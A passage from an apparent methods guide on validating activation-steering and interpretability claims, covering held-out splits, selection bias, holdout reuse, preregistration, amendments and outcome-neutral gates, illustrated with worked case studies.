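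B is the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour, out of two possible answers. The frozen strength and layer are α\* and ℓ\*, and d is +1 if the aim was to increase the behaviour and −1 if it was to reduce it. A claim survives only if it meets both of these conditions:

LCB₉₅[G] > 0

LCB₉₅[ΔAₖ] ≥ −ε for every benchmark k

ΔAₖ is the change in accuracy on held-out questions from benchmark k, and ε is the permitted loss. Raj computed LCB₉₅, a lower confidence bound, by resampling the test items 10,000 times, keeping each item's steered and unsteered results together. So the gain must be clearly above zero, and the data must rule out a loss larger than ε.

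| Permitted loss of accuracy | Choices that left the model unsteered | Choices that steered it | Survived both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Across the 109 distinct interventions, the average gain in behaviour was almost the same on the test prompts (0.124) as on the validation prompts (0.125). Selection bias was probably small because the real effects were large compared with the noise, and because the limit on capability loss often ruled out the strength with the highest behaviour score. Behaviour was also measured as a probability, which is less noisy than a yes-or-no answer.

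At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 interventions met the behaviour condition, but only 9 met the capability condition. The search favours strong interventions that only just stay within the limit, and some of those will have passed on the calibration data by luck. Noise alone can also cause a failure. If steering changes 10% of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but the standard error of the change is about 0.8 points, so the lower bound will usually fall below −1. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate may partly reflect these cautious bounds. A failure at the 1-point limit therefore shows only that the data could not rule out a larger loss.

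The study's rule for failures is "Failure never triggers reselection." Without it, Raj could have replaced each failed intervention with the next-best strength and scored that on the same questions. The held-out questions would then have become another selection split, and an intervention with a 30% chance of passing by luck would have had a 66% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

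Raj also compared each intervention with random directions at the frozen layer, using 20 directions for each of three kinds of control. The random directions' average gains were close to zero. However, the steering vector had a layer and a strength chosen to suit it, while no such search was run for the random directions. Running the same search for each random direction would make the comparison fairer.

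A claim that survives applies only to the three benchmarks. Raj took the interventions selected at the 3-point limit and tested them on other material. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on 64 grade-school maths problems fell by 10.2 points. Considered individually, only 14 of 56 cases showed a clear fall in maths accuracy. None of these results changed the frozen choices.

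### A forecaster that fitted every model it had seen

Selection can also produce a theory that fits the existing cases and fails on the next one. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, asked whether a steering strength tuned in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent that uses tools. For each model, Pinto increased the strength step by step in both settings and found the midpoint, the strength at which steering has half its full effect. The shift is the agent midpoint minus the chat midpoint, so a positive shift means that steering must be stronger in the agent setting to reach half its full effect.

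Pinto had a predictor of this shift that put four cases in exactly the right order, and did so again with five (a rank correlation of +1.000 both times). Before running the experiment on a new model, Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a prediction that the model's shift would be positive and, after adjusting for each model's scale, the largest of six.

Both parts were wrong. The measured shift was −886, with a 95% interval from −945 to −806. The shift is large because Gemma's strengths went up to 4,096, while the other models' maximums were between 13 and 77. The agent reached half the full effect at 62% of the strength needed in chat. Pinto published the forecaster as refuted.

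A perfect correlation on so few cases was weak evidence. Four cases can appear in 24 different orders, so an unrelated predictor gets the order right by luck one time in 24. With five cases, the chance is one in 120. But if the five cases include the original four, a predictor that already fits those will fit the fifth by luck one time in five. Searching through many predictors makes a lucky match more likely. Someone who tries 20 predictors that are unrelated to the outcome and independent of each other has a 57% chance of finding at least one that orders four cases perfectly, and a 15% chance with five.

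A rank correlation also ignores the sign and size of the shifts. Every shift was negative in the four models Pinto used to compare predictors, so a rule that always predicted "negative" would also have been right every time. The straight line that best fitted the earlier data predicted +56 for Gemma, by extrapolating thousands of times beyond the range of those data. A simpler rule from theory, with no fitted parameters, got the sign right.

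One new case was enough to refute this forecaster because the registered prediction included a sign and a rank that the result could contradict. A success would have been weaker evidence, since a guess at the sign alone is right half the time if both signs are equally likely.

### How a test set wears out

If Pinto now revised the forecaster to account for Gemma, the next test would need another new model. Similarly, a held-out set of prompts becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, even if the researcher never sees an individual prompt, because she can learn from the scores which changes suit that set.

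*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes this in machine learning competitions. Teams submit a model, see its score on hidden data, and adjust the model in response. Their leaderboard scores can keep rising while performance on new data stays the same. A private test set like the one in MIB makes overfitting harder, but each returned score still reveals some information about that set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how large the effect can be. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 variables and a random label unrelated to them, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept only the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each.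 She then built a classifier in which the 500 variables with the strongest training correlations voted on the label. Its accuracy on the same holdout set was over 63%.

A variable that passes the check has an average correlation with the holdout labels of about 0.015, which is too small to matter by itself. But the sum of 500 such variables has a mean of about 7.6 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 22. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation falls on the correct side 63% of the time, which accounts for the extra 13 points. A researcher can get a similarly inflated score if she checks attention heads one by one on her test prompts, keeps the ones that help, and then scores them together on the same prompts.

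Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what the holdout reveals. The analyst can use the training data freely, but she reaches the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each quantity she asks about, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm:

1. compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout;
2. returns the training average if the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, so that she learns only that the two roughly agree;
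3. otherwise returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit any single data point's influence on the output. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting but still let the analyst find real patterns in a second dataset that contained them.

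In theory, the reusable holdout can answer an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The number that do can grow roughly with the square of the holdout's size. *The Generic Holdout* compares this with ordinary reuse, where the number of adaptive questions grows only in proportion to the size of the data. The method it proposes returns only yes or no, whereas the reusable holdout also releases estimates.

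These guarantees are hard to use with a few hundred prompts. Suppose a researcher wants 20 adaptive answers accurate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. The theorem for Thresholdout guarantees this with a holdout of about 1.1 million items. If she fixes all 20 questions in advance, a standard bound guarantees the same accuracy with about 330. Because the theorem covers the worst case, smaller holdouts may work in practice, as they did in the simulation, but without the guarantee.

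A simpler result from the same paper is more useful at this scale. If a test would pass a false claim with probability β, and the researcher has already seen k yes-or-no answers from the same data, that probability can rise to at most 2ᵏβ. After three such answers, a false-pass rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.8%. Exact scores reveal much more about the data than yes-or-no answers, so someone who may need to reuse a test set should look only at whether each result passed.

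Hardt presents the reusable holdout as an alternative to pre-registration, which he considers too restrictive for most modern data analysis. For a study with one main claim and a small test set, fixing the analysis in advance takes less effort and far less data. The reusable holdout suits large shared datasets that many people will query for years.

### Cross-validation when prompts are scarce

With 200 prompts, an even three-way split leaves about 67 for the final test, so the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 6 percentage points. Cross-validation uses every prompt for testing. The researcher divides the prompts into, say, five groups called folds, fits the intervention on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once.

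Cross-validation solves the problem of fitting and scoring on the same prompts, but it does not remove selection bias. If she cross-validates 140 useless settings on 200 prompts and their errors are independent, the best score will still be about 59% on average. Dwork and colleagues say that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap would have prevented the overfitting in their simulation.

In nested cross-validation, the researcher sets aside one outer fold of 40 prompts and uses the other 160 to fit vectors and choose a layer and strength through a second round of cross-validation. She scores the chosen setting on the 40 held-out prompts, then repeats the whole process, including the search, for each outer fold. No prompt influences the choice of the setting it is used to test, so with 140 useless settings the expected score is the correct 50%.

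The standard error falls from 6 points to about 3.5 if she treats the 200 results as independent. They are not quite independent, because any two outer training sets share three quarters of their prompts, so the usual interval tends to be too narrow. The search also requires about 112,000 steered responses, compared with about 9,400 for the three-way split.

The larger drawback is that each outer fold may select a different layer and strength, so the final score measures the whole fitting and selection procedure rather than any single vector. If the researcher then fits a final vector to all 200 prompts, that vector has no held-out score of its own. A null result is evidence against the procedure when it uses 160 prompts for fitting and selection, but a better-fitted vector might still work.

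Nested cross-validation is a good choice when prompts are hard to obtain and the claim is about a method. A claim about a particular vector still needs a separate test set. If there are few prompts, the researcher can take the layer and strength from earlier work instead of using a selection split, which leaves more prompts for the test.

She can register nested cross-validation like any other design, by fixing the folds, the range of settings and the selection rule before the first run. Here too, she keeps each family of related prompts in the same fold. If she changes the recipe after seeing the outer scores, none of the 200 prompts can serve as held-out data for the new recipe.

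## Writing down the design before outcomes are seen

A clean split controls which data a researcher uses, but after seeing the held-out outcome she can still decide what to measure, which responses to exclude, how large an effect counts as success and how to describe the result. In the invented study, agreement fell by too little to meet the pass bar. Without a registration, she could have reported that steering corrected 14 of 122 false agreements and left out the eight prompts that changed the other way. That report would have misled readers even though its numbers were correct and the test prompts were new.

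The choice of denominator can change a reported success rate considerably. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) tested an intervention meant to reverse plus and minus signs that Gemma 3 27B had written wrongly in its calculations. On held-out determinants, the intervention reversed 18 signs. This was 14% of all 126 errors, but 27% of the 66 errors where the model still preferred the wrong sign when the team replayed its solution. Among the 41 errors where the model had wrongly written a minus, the intervention reversed 17, or 41%. All three rates come from the same run. The team had registered the 66 cases as the denominator, so its scorecard gives 27%.

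### What a registration contains

A good registration lets a second person score the study from the document and the data alone. For the invented study, it could contain the following:

| Item | Entry | What she could otherwise change later |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Adding the vector lowers agreement with factual mistakes | The direction of the effect |
| Splits | A list of the prompts in each split | Which prompts count as held out |
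| Intervention | Eight layers, five strengths and the rule for choosing among them | The setting, if the first one fails |
| Outcome | The rate of agreement, as scored by a named judge with fixed instructions | The measure or the judge |
| Exclusions | Malformed responses only, and no more than 5% of them | Which responses remain |
| Controls | Twenty random directions of equal size | The comparison that looks best |
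| Pass bar | A fall of at least 8 percentage points | The size of effect that counts |
| Gates | The unmodified model agrees often enough, and the French vector works | Whether a failed check matters |
| Stop rules | End the study if no setting reaches a stated minimum on the selection split | When to give up or carry on |
| Claims | One sentence to publish for each possible outcome | The wording |

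She cannot fill in everything on the first day, because the layer and strength depend on calibration data. She can register the search and the selection rule first, then add the chosen vector, layer and strength in a second dated record before she scores the held-out set.

The registration has to state the pass bar and whether the estimated effect or its whole 95% interval must reach it. Suppose the bar is a fall of 8 points in agreement, and the measured fall is 9 points with a 95% interval from 4 to 14. The estimate meets the bar, but the data do not rule out a fall of 5. The bar should be the smallest effect that would matter for the hypothesis, not the best score from the selection split.

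For the last row, she writes the conclusions before she knows which one she will need. If agreement falls by at least 8 points and the random directions do not match that fall, she will write that this vector lowers agreement on prompts of this kind. If the fall is smaller, she will write that the test did not detect the predicted effect. If a gate fails, she will write that the study did not measure the effect. Conclusions written in advance can still claim too much, but she cannot adjust them to fit the result.

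### Five models and 29 checks

Agarwal and colleagues studied a mistake that language models sometimes make in long calculations, where the model writes the wrong sign and then does everything after it correctly. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because it had written one minus where a plus belonged. The team wanted to know which layers write the sign, and whether intervening at those layers changes it.

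They tested five models on two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts, a calculus technique in which each step introduces a new minus sign. They used 1,000 worked solutions, some with sign errors and some correct, as discovery data to choose the layers, the direction and the pass bars. Another 2,253 solutions were held out. For each test, they replayed the model's own solution up to the sign and compared the model's scores for plus and minus. The lead is the score of the sign the model originally wrote minus the other sign's score. An intervention flips the sign if it pushes the lead below zero.

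Each model had six predictions:

- P1: the lead of the wrong sign peaks in late layers.
- P2: the chosen layers raise the score of the sign that the model writes.
- P3: cases with a minus and cases with a plus separate along one direction.
- P4: removing that direction reduces the lead.
- P5: the same signal affects correct answers in a stated way.
- P6: steering flips errors, while a random direction of equal size does not.

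The details varied by model. For Phi-4, the team predicted that the interventions would flip almost nothing, and they were right.

Before testing a model, the team saved three things in git, a program that records successive versions of files: the registration, the held-out data and the files naming the chosen layers. Gemma had the worst scorecard:

| Prediction | Registered pass bar | Held-out result | Verdict |
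|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Peak at layer 55 or later in at least 50% of errors on each task | 42.9% on determinants, 39.7% on integration | Near-miss |
| P2 | Positive average contribution at layers 55 and 58 | +0.913 and −0.353 | Near-miss |
| P3 | Minus cases score lower than plus cases along the direction | Reversed at layers 58 and 60, as predicted only at 56 | Near-miss |
| P4 | Average lead falls by at least 1.5, and at least 30% of cases beat the random comparison | 1.235 and 26.2% | Near-miss |
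| P5 | None | Description only | Not scored |
| P6 | At least 5% of signs flip at strength 3, and the random direction has almost no effect | 27.3%, with almost no effect from the random direction | Met |

There are 29 checks rather than 30 (five models with six predictions each) because the team withdrew the pass bar for Gemma's P5 on the day of the freeze, before measuring anything. Llama and Phi met all six predictions, Mistral and Qwen met five each, and Gemma met one, for a total of 23.

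Four of the six failures were on Gemma. Mistral failed P1 because the lead peaked late in 55.7% of integration errors, short of the required 60%. Qwen failed P3, the only failure that the team labels a clear miss. The minus and plus cases were in the reverse of the predicted order at both registered layers, 75 and 78, and in the predicted order only at layer 79.

The score of 23 depends on generous counting. It includes Llama's P6, which the team added after the freeze and labels exploratory. Without P6, the score is 22 of 28. Phi's P1 reached 92.2% on integration, below its bar of 95%, but counts as met because Phi's registration judged the two tasks together. Mistral also fell short on integration but got a near-miss. Counting Phi's result as a near-miss too would leave 21 of 28. The total excludes a separate registration for Llama on integration, which met 11 of its 12 bars.

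"Near-miss" is a generous label for some of Gemma's results. A contribution of −0.353 has the wrong sign. A reversed order at two of three layers resembles the result that counted as a clear miss for Qwen. The registrations define how close a near-miss must be, but readers who see only the total will not know that the definition includes results like these.

The bars also differ in difficulty. P6 required 5% of signs to flip in Gemma and 20% or 40% in Mistral, depending on the task. For Llama and Qwen it set no minimum and required only that the average lead fall as the strength increased. That requirement is weak because the average lead can fall a lot while few signs flip. Phi's fell by 8.0, more than Llama's 7.2, yet only 4% of Phi's signs flipped. The team registered the models one after another between 31 August and 15 September 2026 and used earlier results to set later bars. This is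 legitimate, since each model's held-out results were still unknown, but the 29 checks are therefore not repetitions of one test.

The paper is inconsistent about which layers the team froze for Gemma. The scorecard lists layers 55 and 58, with a note that held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. Elsewhere the paper describes 58 and 60 as the frozen pair, and the steering results for that pair contain the same 18 flips that the scorecard counts for P6. If the team chose layer 60 from held-out data, Gemma's steering result is not a held-out result. The frozen files in the repository should show which pair the team froze.

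### Commits, hashes and registries

Readers need to know what a registration contained and when the researcher wrote it. Git gives every saved version, or commit, an identifier computed from its files, its date and the previous version's identifier, so altering an old document changes every later identifier. However, Git takes the date from the researcher's computer, where she can change it, and the owner of a private repository can rebuild the entire history. A private commit therefore helps a team track its own decisions but gives outsiders little evidence of what it wrote and when.

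A researcher can keep her plan private until the results are out by publishing only its hash. When she releases the plan with the results, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the plan hasn't changed. A SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A short plan such as "the shift will be positive" needs a random string added before hashing, because a reader could otherwise discover it by hashing likely sentences. The larger weakness is that she could publish hashes of twenty contradictory plans and reveal only the one that came true.

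A third-party registry, such as the Open Science Framework, keeps its own dated copy, which the author cannot quietly replace.

| Record | Evidence about content | Evidence about date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private git commit | Consistent with later commits, unless the owner rewrote them | The author's word | Whether this is the original history |
| Published hash | The revealed file is exactly the one she hashed | As good as the place where she posted it | How many other plans she hashed |
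| Third-party registry | The registry holds the file | The registry's own record | Whether she registered other versions elsewhere |

None of these records shows that the researcher had not already run the experiment. This matters more for open language models than for clinical trials, because a researcher can run many of these tests in an afternoon and leave no trace. A test set that somebody else holds, like the private one in MIB, protects better against this.

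Agarwal and colleagues publish their commit identifiers and say they uploaded each registration before the held-out run. For Qwen, the commit history shows a freeze on 31 August and results on 3 and 5 September. A public upload can leave independent evidence of the order of events, such as a copy someone else made at the time. Without that evidence, readers have only the team's account of the order.

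Researchers can also hash their data. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, deposited 336 data files in the research archive Zenodo with a SHA-256 hash for each, so readers can confirm that a file has not changed since the deposit. The registrations are in a separate public repository, so the Zenodo record does not date the predictions.

### Amendments and deviations

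Researchers often discover a problem with their plan after registering it. If they change the registration before seeing the outcome that the change affects, the change is called an amendment. Departing from the plan without amending it is called a deviation.

Reblitz-Richardson studied whether a chat model relies on a narrow signal of harm or on broader moral content when it refuses a request. The study has three registrations. When the analysis had to change, the policy was to commit a dated amendment before running the new calculation, so that readers could tell predictions from later discoveries.

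Amendment 16.3 concerns a follow-up test on Llama 3.1 8B that needed four moral directions an earlier session had not saved. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed them and compared each one's overlap with the harm direction to its earlier value. Three matched, but the fourth was 0.157 in one calculation and 0.018 in the other. The overlap between harm and the space spanned by all four directions was 0.336 in one calculation and 0.367 in the other, within the permitted difference of 0.05. The amendment allows the test to go ahead based on this second comparison.

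The rule makes mathematical sense because when two directions account for almost the same amount of variance, a small change in the calculation can rotate them into each other while the space they span stays nearly the same. The amendment was a sensible precaution if it came before the check on individual directions failed, but if it came afterwards, it replaced a failed check with one that passed, and readers should treat the result as exploratory.

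The study also had to change the layer it measured. The first comparison of Llama with OLMo 3 7B tested whether adding harmful content affects refusal more than removing it does. At layer 16, the two models differed by 1.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, but further tests suggested that whether Llama would refuse was already determined by that layer. At layer 12, the difference was 0.26, and the data did not clearly separate the models. The paper describes layer 12 as one of several reasonable choices between 8 and 14. Reporting the comparison at all of them would show how much the result depends on the layer chosen.

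A deviation can also happen because the code does not follow the plan. Two of Pinto's registrations for the study of steering in chat and agent settings excluded steering strengths above a ceiling, beyond which the settings differ no more than they do under random directions, but the code fitted its curves to all strengths. Among the results that passed Pinto's checks, only Llama 3.1 8B had a clearly positive shift, +1.013 with a 95% interval from 0.777 to 1.273. Under the registered rule, the shift is +1.352 and the interval, from −0.034 to 1.587, includes zero. The claim that shifts occur in both directions is therefore much less secure than the first analysis suggests. Pinto reports both versions, which is the right way to handle a deviation.

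An amendment made before outcomes are seen can still weaken a study. Agarwal and colleagues withdrew the pass bar for Gemma's P5 before measuring anything. This avoided fitting the bar to the result, but it also removed one of the ways their hypothesis could fail.

### A prediction that came out backwards

Registering the predicted direction of an effect makes it hard to present a surprise as expected. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested a geometric idea about sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. If someone carries an arrow around a triangle on a globe without turning it, the arrow comes back pointing in a different direction. Holonomy is this kind of rotation. Richards measured the rotation around small loops in a plane inside the model's activation space and divided it by the loop's area.

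The prediction was that holonomy would be larger in meaningful planes. The design compared "active" planes, built from two features active on the passage, with "mixed" planes, built from one active and one inactive feature, and with random planes. Testing these three kinds of plane at two levels of magnitude on 390 passages gave 2,340 measurements. The design included two magnitude levels because active planes tend to contain a larger part of the model's activation, which could affect holonomy whatever the features mean.

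Richards fixed four possible verdicts by comparing the 95% interval with a threshold for the smallest difference that would matter:

- corroborated, if the whole interval lies above the threshold;
- falsified, if the whole interval lies below it;
- inconclusive, if the interval includes it;
- undefined, if the planes cannot be compared at the same magnitude.

The difference in log holonomy between active and mixed planes was −0.294 (interval −0.440 to −0.149). If the logarithms are natural, active planes had about 25% less holonomy than mixed ones (interval 14% to 36% less). The verdict was "falsified". A second prediction, that holonomy would rise from random to mixed to active planes, was undefined because the three kinds could not be matched in magnitude.

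Richards does not claim that meaning suppresses holonomy, although it would have been easy to write a paper arguing this without a registration. Active planes used the pair of features with the strongest joint activity, while the inactive partner in a mixed plane was random, so the planes differed in more than whether their features were active. Richards ran further checks after the freeze and reports them separately from the verdict; one showed that measurement distortion could account for some of the difference.

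The verdict rule uses "falsified" for both a reversed effect and a positive effect too small to matter, although these have different implications for the theory. A registration that predicts a direction could add a fifth verdict for an interval that lies entirely on the wrong side of zero. Richards also dates the freeze to before anyone inspected the measurements, which is a weaker safeguard than a freeze before the measurements existed. Checking that the analysed file is identical to the frozen one shows that the data weren't changed in between, but someone could still have looked at them before the freeze.

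### Rules that nobody could apply

A registration can list outcomes that the analysis is unable to report. Pinto checked for this problem by searching the code for each possible verdict of all 299 decision rules registered for the project. If no code could produce a verdict's label, the study could not have reported that verdict, whatever the data showed.

Twelve labels without code belonged to finished studies. Eight had an explanation: three described a stage that never ran, three belonged to rules that could not be evaluated or that Pinto had withdrawn, and two were names of preconditions. The other four were defects. They were the alternative outcomes of two rules that nobody had ever scored because neither had any code. Pinto then wrote the missing analyses. Both predictions came true, but Pinto had already seen the data and does not count them as blind tests. Another 20 labels without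 code belonged to studies that had not yet run.

An early version of the search matched labels so loosely that it found code for all 40 labels that had none at the time. Pinto tightened the rule and tested the new version on 170 verdicts that the code had definitely produced, and it found every one. This test checks that the search doesn't report code as missing when it exists, but the loose version would have passed it too. Planting some labels that no code can produce would test whether the search finds code that doesn't exist.

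A search for labels also misses rules that the code applies only in part. One of Pinto's registered checks required steering to change behaviour by at least 25 percentage points and to beat random directions. The code tested only the first condition. Applying the second condition afterwards removes one of the study's results, and which result it removes depends on the outcome measure.

Pinto's use of an automated research system may be part of the explanation. The system wrote the registrations, built the tests, ran the experiments and scored the results, while Pinto chose the questions and decided what to claim. Such a system can generate rules faster than anyone can read them. At one point the project had 44 registered designs, but the draft methods section described only ten. Pinto later added the missing descriptions.

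Researchers can find most of these problems before the freeze by running the scoring code on made-up results. In the invented study, the researcher could enter a fall of 12 points, a fall of 3 points and a failed gate, and check that each produces the verdict she registered for it.

### The case against registering exploratory work

*Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP). It suggests questions that researchers could answer in advance for different kinds of study. It also supports registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before the results exist, so that a null result does not count against publication.

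Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux responded with *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a dialogue that gives arguments for and against. One worry is that registration could push the field towards confirmatory studies and make researchers less willing to take risks. Authors might also register ideas just to claim them first, or write a hypothesis after they know the result.

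The objection about exploration is reasonable in interpretability, where researchers often cannot name the right layer or direction until they have looked inside the model. A registration that fixed layer 16 for both models would have committed Reblitz-Richardson to a misleading comparison, and it took unplanned work to find out why it was misleading. Gemma's scorecard shows the same problem, because the registered layers turned out to be a poor choice. There is also some sign of the caution that the critics fear, since a bar of 5% is easy to meet when 27% of signs flip.

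But these cases are mainly reasons not to register too early. Agarwal and colleagues explored freely on their discovery data and registered only the tests that followed. Researchers in this field can often use a program to generate more test matrices or prompts, whereas a psychologist has to recruit more people. Even so, Gemma makes so few sign errors that the team needed 4,050 determinant problems to collect 218 of them. When a behaviour is too rare to collect a second set of cases, the researcher can still publish the findings as exploratory and describe the test that would confirm them.

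## Gates that must pass before an outcome is interpreted

A registration fixes what counts as success, but the experiment may still not run as intended. If a bug keeps the steering vector from reaching the model, the behaviour will not change, and a researcher who sees only the final score will record a null result. Gates such as the French-vector check in the invented study are meant to catch these failures.

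Journals that publish registered reports ask for such checks, which they call outcome-neutral criteria. The usual examples are positive controls and checks for floor and ceiling effects, which occur when scores are already so low or so high that they cannot move. A check is outcome-neutral if its result does not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. The French vector check qualifies because whether that vector works does not depend on what the agreement vector does. Requiring the agreement vector to lower agreement on the spare prompts would not be neutral, because this check is more likely to fail when the hypothesis is false. Using it as a gate would discard much of the evidence against the hypothesis as failed experiments.

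### What each gate catches

| Gate | What must hold | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Usable cases | Enough prompts show the behaviour under study | An estimate too imprecise for any verdict |
| Competence | The unmodified model can do the task, and its score has room to move | A floor or ceiling that hides the effect |
| Manipulation check | The intervention ran and changed the intended activations | A bug, or a vector that never reached the model |
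| Positive control | A known effect appears in the same test | A test too insensitive to detect the effect |
| Matched random controls | Random directions of equal size have little effect | A behaviour that any disturbance would change |
| Coherent output | Responses stay readable, and the judge scores them correctly | Damage or scoring errors that look like an effect |

A manipulation check can start by testing that the intervention code works. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steer models that must decide whether to use a tool, such as a flight search. Before reading any result, they run the whole procedure with the steering strength set to zero, which must reproduce the unmodified model's choices exactly. They also record both the intended size of the change and the size that reached the model.

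An automatic judge that scores free-text responses needs its own gate. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) had three people label 1,368 responses and compared the judge's labels with theirs. They had registered a minimum F1 score of 0.80, where F1 combines the share of each label's cases that the judge finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The judge scored 0.562, so they kept the human-rated results as confirmatory and treated results scored only by the judge as descriptive.

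Random controls are only partly outcome-neutral. A researcher can check on calibration data whether random directions disturb the behaviour, and the result does not depend on whether her hypothesis is true. But the comparison between her vector and those directions is part of the outcome, so it belongs in the success criterion.

### A trigger that never fired

Xun's study of a small transformer shows what can happen without a binding manipulation check. The model has 25.7 million parameters and answers questions about cause and effect in invented "worlds", each with its own variables and data. In a confounded world, correlation is a poor guide to causation, just as people who take a helpful medicine may still be sicker than people who don't. The model followed the correlation in these worlds, even though a probe could read the causal structure from its activations. Xun wanted to find where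 the model suppressed this information and get the model to use it.

The main measure starts from the slope Δ, the change in the model's answer when the cause changes by one unit. Blanking out the observational evidence shifts this slope. The release rate R is the share of that shift which an intervention reproduces:

R = (Δ with intervention − Δ original) / (Δ with evidence blanked − Δ original)

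An R of 1 means the intervention reproduced the whole shift, and 0 means it had no effect. When blanking the evidence barely changes the slope, R's denominator is close to zero and R is meaningless, so Xun counted a world as measurable only if the shift was at least 0.05. An early gate required 25 measurable worlds out of 50, but only 11 qualified. The registration specified what to do if this gate failed, which led to a redesign.

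For the next stage, Xun screened 608 worlds and found 48 eligible, above the registered minimum of 40. In each one, Xun replaced the activations at the evidence tokens with those from a counterpart run without the suppression. At the best site, in layers 2 and 3, the mean release rate was 0.889, above the threshold of 0.5. The replacements also beat their two controls by 0.563 and 0.854, with both 97.5% intervals above zero. This is good evidence that the site can control the behaviour, though only in the 7.9% of worlds that were eligible.

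A transplant needs the counterpart run, which is not available in practice. Xun therefore built a pipeline that works from the prompt alone. A small probe, the trigger, predicts whether the prompt comes from a world where the model needs help. If so, the pipeline adds a vector at the site found earlier. Xun calls this trigger a gate, but it is part of the intervention and does not check whether the study is valid.

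To score the pipeline on 50 held-out confounded worlds, Xun fitted a straight line to the model's answers:

estimated effect = a × true effect + b

A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0. The error measure is b, the constant pull towards the misleading correlation. The pipeline failed three of its five registered criteria. Its b had to fall to 0.08 or less but was 0.382. It gave the wrong sign in 25 of the 27 worlds with a negative effect, where the limit was 14, and the trigger fired on about 7% of ordinary prompts, where the limit was 2%.

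Xun first wrote in the log that the injection disturbed the model's behaviour without any benefit. But according to the records of individual responses, the trigger had fired on none of the 2,400 generations from worlds that needed the intervention, so the pipeline had never injected anything there. The error of 0.382 and the 25 wrong signs both came from the unmodified model. Xun corrected the entry and reported the mistake.

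Two intermediate statistics could have served as warnings, although Xun writes that none did. The value of a changed by exactly 0.0, which counted as a pass on the scorecard because the criterion was that a should stay stable. A paired test of correct answers before and after the intervention had no p-value because no world had changed in either direction. An intervention that runs will rarely leave every result exactly the same. Xun counted how often the trigger fired, but only as a diagnostic with no threshold. A registered minimum would have exposed the failure before anyone interpreted the error measure.

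There were also too few calibration data to show that the trigger worked. Xun divided 40 worlds into sets of 24, 8 and 8, and the trigger never fired on an ordinary world in the validation set. Even if all eight validation worlds were ordinary, zero firings would be compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, so the result could not show that the rate would stay below 2%. The trigger caught half of the validation worlds that needed help, but there were probably only about two of these, since only nine of the 40 worlds needed help.

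### How far the pre-written conclusion goes

The failed run did not show whether the vector would have worked if the trigger had fired. Xun registered a follow-up without the trigger before collecting any data for it. For each prompt, the new procedure computes the average activations with the observational evidence and without it, takes the difference between the two averages, and always adds that difference at the chosen site.

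| Strength | Error b (bar: 0.08 or less) | Response to the true effect, a (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.572 |

The intervention now had an effect, but the error was still more than three times the allowed maximum. Computing a new vector for each prompt worked almost no better than using one fixed vector. The conclusion registered in advance for this outcome was that "the linear release family, fixed and adaptive alike, is bounded as a whole", at this site and resolution.

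Xun describes the error as reaching a plateau, but it was still falling at the highest strength. A straight line through the last two points would reach the bar of 0.08 at a strength of about 3. If the drop in error instead kept shrinking by the same proportion with each further step of 0.5, the error would level off at about 0.17 and never reach the bar. Three points, only two of them at non-zero strengths, are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

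The last column gives a better reason to doubt that increasing the strength would help, because the model's response to the true effect weakened along with its error. If that trend also continued in a straight line, a would be only about 0.16 at a strength of 3, and the model would have almost stopped responding to the causes it was supposed to reason about. The earlier test allowed a to change by at most 0.10, and it changed by more than that at both strengths in the follow-up.

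The word "family" is also too broad. Replacing an activation h with another activation g is the same as adding the vector g − h, so the successful transplant was an addition, with a different vector at each token. The follow-up used one averaged vector per prompt, and the averaging may be why it failed. Xun's phrase "at this site and resolution" may be meant to cover this. Xun also never searched for a better direction, for example by optimising one on calibration data.

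The two stages also used different worlds. The transplant succeeded in 48 worlds chosen partly because blanking the evidence changed the answer, while the follow-up used 50 confounded worlds without that selection. If most of those 50 resembled the 39 that failed the early gate, blanking the evidence had little effect for a vector to capture. The data show only that averaged difference vectors at this site, at strengths of 0.5 and 1, did not reach the threshold on these worlds.

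### Checking that a strict test can be passed

A positive control can test a decision rule as well as an experimental setup. Luo and colleagues asked whether a steering vector's effect is specific to that vector or whether many other directions would do as well. They steered Qwen3-14B with a vector for reducing sycophancy and compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds:

- random directions;
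- random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most;
- directions built from the same pairs of prompts as the real vector, but with the two sides of each pair swapped at random.

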